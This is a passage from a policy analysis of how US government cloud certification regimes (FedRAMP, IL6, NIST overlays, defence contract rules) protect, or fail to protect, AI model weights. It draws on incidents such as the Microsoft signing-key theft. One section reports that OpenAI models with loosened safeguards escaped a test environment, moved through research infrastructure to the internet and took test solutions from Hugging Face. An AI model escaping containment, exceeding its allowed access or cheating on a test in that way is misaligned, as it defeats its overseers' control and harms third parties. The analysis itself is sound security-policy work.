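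The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, through an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access. It had that log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. When the board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

A developer whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock would be in a worse position than the State Department because it has no access to the logs.

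### Foreign engineers on defence clouds

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. It described a risk of spying but no confirmed theft.

There were rules against this. Cloud providers had to show that staff who worked with federal data had the right access authorizations and background screening, and the Defense Department added citizenship requirements. Microsoft responded by having US citizens with security clearances, whom it called digital escorts, supervise the foreign engineers. The nearest NIST control, MA-5 (maintenance personnel), permits such supervision but requires supervisors to have technical competence as well as the right access. According to ProPublica, the escorts often lacked the expertise to police the engineers' work. Without that expertise, a supervisor with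 a clearance cannot tell a repair from a hidden back door and offers little protection.

Reviewers had little chance of noticing Microsoft's use of engineers in China. The company's 2025 security plan for the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign engineers. Microsoft has said that it told the department about the arrangement. FDD (2025), a policy institute in Washington, described the plan's account of escorts as vague and argued that Microsoft may have misled the third parties responsible for security screening. Assessors work from the plan, so an omission from it can go undetected through every annual assessment. Pentagon officials did not notice the practice through three administrations.

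Microsoft also used escorts outside defence. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had a similar arrangement in GCC, and the Justice Department learned from a news report that GCC High relied on escorts too, despite the department's rule that only US citizens may help maintain its systems. Microsoft acknowledged that it had left foreign engineers out of the written plan it gave the department, but said it had told officials there before 2020.

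Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using China-based engineers for Defense Department clouds. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) that the Pentagon then barred all its technology vendors from using personnel based in China.

### How inheritance spreads a failure

Neither failure was limited to one agency. An agency that uses an authorized cloud marks key management and the screening of the cloud's staff as inherited controls, and its own assessor does not test them again. If the cloud provider gets one of these controls wrong, every system that inherits it has the same weakness, even if the parts of the security plan written for that system are accurate. This includes the systems of application vendors that built on the cloud and of the agencies that buy from them.

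Suppose 100 agency systems need the same control, and a control has a 2% chance of failing in a given year.

| | Each agency runs its own control | All 100 inherit one control |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems affected in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one system fails | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail together | Practically zero | 2% |

The first column assumes that the failures are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰. Inheritance leaves the average unchanged but replaces frequent small failures with a rare failure that affects everyone. A large cloud provider probably also runs most controls better than a typical agency could, which would lower the 2%. It can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once. But a control that protects 100 agencies is worth far more effort to an attacker than one that protects a single agency.

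Model weights could be exposed in the same way. A host that serves models from many developers may keep each model in a separate account, as AWS does, but use one identity system to control access to all of them. An attacker who could forge that system's tokens might reach every developer's weights despite the separate accounts. The stolen Microsoft key came from a consumer product but gave access to government mail, so the separation of a government region depends on its identity checks. A forged token would be much less useful to an outsider at IL6, because the service accepts connections only from closed networks.

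### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's certification

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, moved through parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure to a machine with internet access, and took test solutions from a Hugging Face database.

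OpenAI kept its FedRAMP status after the incident. On 22 November 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace still listed ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform as certified at Class C, in the normal stage of ongoing certification. Waterman discussed the attack at a conference on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had identified its models as the source. He said that companies that cannot fix a known, exploitable, internet-exposed flaw within days should not sell to the government. He was criticizing slow patching in general and announced no enforcement action against any provider.

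Agencies also kept their access to one of the models involved. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers received the GPT-5.6 family one day after its public release on 9 July. That was before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received the models in late July, after the disclosure. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and were concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack in real time.

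FedRAMP's inaction is consistent with its rules. The certification covers a particular service, and the attack began in a research environment that is presumably outside its boundary. FedRAMP's definition of a reportable incident also depends on harm to federal customer data, which the reported account does not mention. These limits are reasonable for an agency that wants its prompts kept safe. They are less reassuring for someone worried about the weights, because a developer's original copies are likely to be in or near its research systems, and the certification provides no evidence about the security of those systems.

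FedRAMP did threaten to revoke other certifications that summer, because the providers had not answered its email. It tests whether providers respond to emergency messages, and in April it reported that 80% of services, and 88% of those at High, had replied to one such test (FedRAMP, 2026). After a later test, it gave providers that still had not replied until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or lose their certification the next day (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider that ignores emergency messages is a real danger, and failure to reply is also much easier to prove than poor security.

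### What a class claims to measure

Defenders of FedRAMP can accept most of these criticisms and still think the system worthwhile. An authorization sets a minimum standard. Without it, each agency would have to examine each cloud alone, and many would do so badly. Even the Justice Department's embrace of GCC High was partly sensible, since the department considered the cloud an improvement on old government data centres. A baseline can still be useful even though none could guarantee stopping a state that steals a signing key.

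FedRAMP also says that its classes, which describe how much information a provider supplies, do not rank security. It wrote in 2026 that many companies with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. A Class B service could therefore be harder to break into than a Class D one.

This answers the criticism that FedRAMP promises too much, but it doesn't resolve the GCC High case. Because the reviewers could not get detailed information about GCC High, the service should have fallen short of High by FedRAMP's own narrower measure, but it was still authorized.

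The 2026 text also makes it easy to read a class as a judgment about security. It gives each class a "presumption of adequacy", under which Class D is presumed adequate for most agency systems whatever their impact level. FedRAMP tells agencies to make their own decision about each use, but an official with little time and no specialist staff may well rely on the presumption alone.

### Does continuous evidence answer the criticism?

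FedRAMP has responded to the weakness of paperwork mainly by asking for continuous, automated evidence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP criticised its old continuous monitoring as little more than periodic vulnerability scans. Providers must now write a quarterly report that lists the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept and any incidents, or attests that there were none. Services on the 20x route must also check the condition of their machine-based systems at least every three days. The rules generally require providers to supply this information in a structured format that an agency's software can read, so an agency could in principle track changes across dozens of services without opening a document.

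This would help with some of the failures above. An automated check could flag a signing key still in use two years after its planned retirement, and agencies could learn from the quarterly report that the provider had accepted the delay. Software can also test each connection and list the unencrypted ones, which is better evidence than a diagram drawn once. But the test covers only the connections the provider has listed, and according to ProPublica, even Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its products.

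The flaw that let a consumer key open government mail is harder for automated checks to catch, because a provider writes checks for problems it has thought of. Software can record which escort supervised which engineer, but not whether the escort understood the work. Automated evidence is harder to stage than a demonstration, but the provider still builds the tools that produce it. An assessor paid by the provider has to establish that those tools measure what the provider says they do.

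OpenAI, which went through the 20x pilot, says the route did not force a choice between speed and rigour. That may be true, but OpenAI benefits from fast approval, so it is not the best judge. An outside test would compare how often serious flaws turn up in 20x and Rev5 services after certification, but the first full 20x certifications date only from 2026.

For FedRAMP High, the question is still mostly theoretical, because FedRAMP has not yet opened 20x to Class D. Existing High services must adopt the quarterly reports by the first independent assessment they start after 1 January 2027. Until then, an agency that runs a frontier model on one of these services relies mainly on the older kind of evidence, which the GCC High reviewers found inadequate.

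## What would make these regimes fit model weights?

Better evidence would show more reliably whether a host meets its controls, but those controls would still protect weights mostly as a side effect. Proposals to change this range from extra guidance for assessors to government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The finished proposals are voluntary guidance, while those that could bind a host or a developer are still drafts, bills, or instructions to write rules later.

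### Overlays for AI systems

An overlay looks like the natural tool, because it keeps the existing control catalogue and changes what the controls cover. It could specify that SC-28 protects the weight file as well as customer data, and that AC-3(2) requires two people to approve any bulk copy. A host could then no longer pass an assessment if a single administrator could copy the file alone.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for overlays covering five situations: adapting and using language models, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. (NIST adopted the title in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The paper lists model weights among the components the overlays will address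 and confidentiality among their goals, so the overlays could protect weights from theft as well as tampering.

None of the five situations covers a company hosting another company's model. The overlay for developers comes closest. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to two earlier NIST publications, one on secure development practices for generative AI and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. This overlay would help protect the developer's original weights. But when a host serves the model, the developer's systems lie outside the authorization boundary, and the overlay would not cover the host's copy unless the host adopted it too.

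Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, its project page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline that NIST (2026) released in January for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications or scores credit. Foreign intelligence services probably want those models less than frontier models. In January, NIST also marked the developer mapping as "resources pending".

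A finished overlay would not be binding by itself, because NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the overlay's suggestions as they like. FedRAMP or DISA would have to make it part of a baseline, but FedRAMP has been leaving more of these choices to providers.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies, published its own selection of controls before NIST's project began. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) selects controls from SP 800-53 that matter more when a system contains AI, and applies them separately to the system's infrastructure, software, model and data. It also provides questions for assessors to ask. The extra work therefore falls on whoever plans or performs the assessment. MITRE says its framework is not an official government position.

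SAFE-AI mainly concerns how a system behaves and what data it might reveal. It stresses attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, Kressel and colleagues advise treating the model itself as sensitive. That advice would keep secret the weights of a model fine-tuned on agency records, but not those of the commercial model it started from. They also leave the categorization step of the government's process unchanged, so a thief's interest in the weights would still not affect the system's rating.

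The Defense Department has its own guide for AI systems that it, or a contractor acting for it, operates. DoD (2025) links threats to controls from CNSSI 1253 and tells organizations to protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems, warning that failure to do so could let unauthorized people view the model. It addresses the secrecy of the model more clearly than SAFE-AI does, although stakeholders still choose which of the suggested controls are appropriate and feasible.

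DoD also wants a model's developers to see the vulnerabilities in the underlying infrastructure, so that they know what protection the model inherits. If this applied to commercial models served by a cloud host, their developers would gain some of the visibility they now lack. However, the guide seems to refer to data scientists who build a model within a defence programme, and it does not require a cloud host to share its assessment with an outside supplier.

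### A column for the developer

The Cloud Security Alliance, an association that writes security guidance for cloud services, already includes model developers in its AI controls matrix. The matrix has 18 domains and sets separate duties for model providers, application providers, and providers of the services that connect models to tools and data. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes an application provider accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and in the products it offers.

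If the same principle applies to model providers, the matrix solves less of the problem than it seems to. On Amazon Bedrock, the developer would answer for its training systems and the file it delivers, and AWS would answer for the account that holds the delivered copy. This division is sensible and would give the developer a clear reason to sign the file, but it would not let the developer see who opened the copy at AWS. The Cloud Security Alliance asks each provider for an independent assessment at least once a year, but each assessment covers only the components that provider is responsible for. The developer's assessor would therefore stop where AWS's responsibility begins, as a FedRAMP assessor does.

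The matrix therefore adds a column for what the developer must do. The government's paperwork also has no place to record what the host owes the developer, and a weight-specific annex to the responsibility matrix could provide one with little effort. The table sketches such an annex for a host-served model, with invented answers as examples.

| Question for the host | Related control | Example of an answer |
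|---|---|---|
| Where is every copy of the weights, including backups and test copies? | CM-8 (system component inventory) | A list by region, which the host updates monthly |
| Who can open or export the file? | AC-3(2) | Four named roles, with two people from separate teams approving each export |
| Does encryption at rest cover the weights, and who controls the key? | SC-28 | Yes, and the developer can withdraw the key |
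| How fast can data leave the machines that hold the file? | SC-7(10) | A fixed cap, and two attempts a year to smuggle out a dummy file |
| Who learns of a suspected theft? | IR-6(3) | The developer, within 24 hours, even if no agency data is affected |
| When does the host delete the weights? | MP-6 | Within 30 days of withdrawing the model |

A host that has negotiated a contract with a developer probably knows most of these answers, and the annex would let an agency's authorizing official read them. Blanks, such as an empty export row, would also give the agency useful information.

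Hosts could fairly object that a document describing how they guard a valuable file would help an attacker, so the annex would have to stay in the restricted part of the security package. A harder objection to answer is that an assessor working from an annex will not look for a copy of the weights that the host forgot to list, just as reviewers of Microsoft's security plan had little chance of noticing its foreign engineers. FedRAMP also does not certify supplementary material, so unless it changed that rule, the assessor might not test the host's responses at all.

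FedRAMP could require the annex for every hosted model. A civilian agency acting alone would have to show a demonstrable need, whereas a defence mission owner can already write the underlying controls into its contract. The security decision record is replacing the system security plan, so it would be practical to put these answers in the record before existing Rev5 providers must adopt it in August 2027.

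### Duties for defence contractors

Congress has gone further than the standards bodies in one respect, because it can bind companies through their contracts. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. According to Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise contractors, the Department must then build the framework into its contract clauses and its contractor certification programme, CMMC. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department, so it would cover both the host and the developer if both held contracts.

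How much this helps protect weights depends on whose risk the framework measures. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) quotes the provision's aim as mitigating risks to the Department. Theft that gave an enemy the model that American forces use would surely count as such a risk. Theft of a civilian model that the Department uses only for office work is a weaker case. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against its costs, which gives contractors a legal basis for resisting the most expensive ones. Advocates of AI regulation still welcomed the section, which ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists as one of the five.

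Section 1512 of the same act applies to the Department itself. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it requires a security policy for AI systems within 180 days, a deadline that fell in mid-June 2026, and a report by 31 August.

A newer bill, S. 5601, mentions weights by name. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have or seek defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. A large application vendor would therefore be covered even if it had never trained a model.

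Covered contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access, and prevent the theft of models and weights, and recertify that information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to notify the Department of anything that poses an acute national security risk. That would close part of the reporting gap in FedRAMP's rules.

The bill still calls for reports and sets no minimum level of protection, so a contractor could comply by truthfully describing weak protection. The reports would go to the Department, and in serious cases on to Congress. If weights were stolen from a host, their developer might therefore still have to rely on its contract with the host to learn of the theft. If the final wording applied only to incidents affecting a contractor's own models, a host could argue that another developer's weights were not covered.

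S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers first pass it or add it to another bill. The next defence authorization act is the obvious candidate. The House passed its version of that act, but a Senate vote to move towards debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* (2026). At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers as still pressing for additions.

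A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft text for the act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but also a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models. A department ordered to install new models quickly will be less willing to conduct a long review of who can copy them.

### Standards for AI data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST published a first draft towards them in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) acknowledges that no established standards exist yet. It names model theft as a major threat and describes a "Trust Dilemma" among the users of a shared data centre, the owners of the models in it and the company that operates it. It thus treats the developer as a party with its own interest in the weights, an interest the FedRAMP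 template does not recognise.

Their suggestions resemble some of RAND's. They recommend confidential computing and note that high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. They want a person to give final approval for critical actions, though their example is putting a model into production, not copying it. They also warn that if the operator of a shared processor does not clear its memory after each task, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

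The draft is an analysis and contains no controls that an assessor could test. It covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves buildings, staff, power and cooling equipment and the supply chain to a related project, although a bribed technician or an altered chip could defeat good software. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which NIST wrote for supercomputers with staff from the national laboratories. The overlay gives them a tested starting point, but supercomputer centres have different problems because they do not usually sell model outputs to millions of unknown customers.

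Comments on the draft closed on 25 September. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (Wiley, published on Mondaq, 2026) predicts that the draft will matter even though it is voluntary, because earlier NIST publications later became conditions of federal contracts. It also notes that the draft presents security as a shared responsibility but puts most of the work on operators, and it urges companies to ask for flexibility. For the weights of a hosted model, the emphasis on operators is mostly right, since the operator controls the machines.

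Another approach is to narrow the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* analyses gaps in existing standards for sites that have one owner and one tenant and only train frontier models. It warns that the problem becomes much more complex with other forms of ownership or with inference (running finished models). A government cloud region that serves models from many developers has both complications, so standards for training sites would protect a developer's own copy of the weights long before they suited the copy an agency uses.

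### A sprint towards SL5

Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, proposes that the government develop the protection itself. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little because a theft harms many people other than the developer, and because a developer that pays for heavy security may fall behind rivals that do not. As evidence, Nevo points out that Google DeepMind had planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

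The White House would lead a two- to three-year effort. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would find ways to rewrite insecure software. The cybersecurity agency CISA would develop staff screening with help from the agency that clears defence contractors. The Energy or Defense Department would run small pilot sites that serve finished models but do not train large ones. Full SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships like those at the national laboratories.

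The pilot sites are most directly relevant to hosted models. Nevo wants them to run sensitive work for government clients and, in an emergency, to house a model whose danger becomes clear only after training. The stated aim is "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools ready and decide later whether to use them. This answers the complaint that heavy security slows AI progress, since nobody would have to adopt the tools, but the weights would get no added protection until somebody did.

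The funding may be ready before the plan. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It depends on a special budget procedure that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated", and MeriTalk's article does not link the request to a security level. If Congress approves the money, designing for SL4 or SL5 will be cheapest before construction starts.

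Test attacks are one part of the sprint that could start before any buildings are ready. Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials. The Defense Department already has the right to attack IL6 services, so it could start by telling its testers to try to take a weight file, or a dummy file of the same size. This would produce the evidence that nobody has published so far.

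### Should the strongest models run only at IL6?

The government could achieve some of this immediately with a simple rule that it run the most capable models only at IL6 or above. The buildings, closed networks and cleared staff already exist, and the duty would fall on the host. An official would have to decide which models the rule covers, perhaps using capability thresholds like Anthropic's.

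The rule does little to protect a model that is also sold to the public. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example (5% a year for the commercial copy, 2% for FedRAMP High and 0.5% for IL6), removing the FedRAMP High copy lowers the chance of at least one theft from 7.4% to about 5.5%. Removing the commercial copy as well would lower it to 0.5%, but the developer would lose most of its customers.

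It makes more sense for a model that the developer does not sell, because then the government copy may be the easiest to reach outside the developer's own network. If the two government copies are the only ones, the same figures give a yearly chance of about 2.5%, which the rule cuts to 0.5%. The developer's original would then probably be the least secure copy.

The loss of access would be severe, because users can reach IL6 services only over closed networks. A benefits office or a public health agency would have to use a weaker model, and so would the civilian staff who defend government networks. New models might also arrive later if each one counted as a significant change requiring 30 days' notice.

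The rule would also have to require two approvals for copying weights, because IL6 leaves that choice to the host.

### Cost against gain

The entries below are rough judgments, because nobody has published prices for most of these measures.

| Option | Delay | Price | Lost access | Gain for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex to the responsibility matrix | Months | Staff and assessor time | None | Reveals gaps, and closes those the host agrees to fix |
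| NIST overlay in a baseline | Probably years | New tests and key handling at each host | Little | Large if it sets values for weights |
| Defence contract rules | Depends on the Department | Compliance costs, which it must weigh against benefits | Some small vendors may leave | Binds hosts and developers that sell to the Department |
| Government-owned SL5 sites | Two to three years or more | Tens of billions of dollars | Only work that tolerates isolation fits | Very large for the copy inside |
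| IL6 only | Weeks or more for each model | More dedicated hardware and cleared staff | Most civilian users | Small if a commercial copy exists, larger if not |

The annex offers the most benefit for the effort, mainly because it takes so little. It would also help the slower measures, since neither NIST nor the Defense Department can set a sensible limit on exports of weights without knowing what hosts do now. A developer that wants protection sooner can ask for the same answers before it delivers the next model.

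The expensive options are harder to judge because their value depends on how dangerous the next models are. If the theft of a model would mainly cost its developer money, closing off civilian agencies is not worth it. If it would let a hostile state build weapons it otherwise could not, even tens of billions of dollars may be worth spending, but the spending has to start years before anyone knows which case applies. Delay can also harm security directly, because it would leave defenders in civilian agencies with weaker models than the ones attackers rent or steal.
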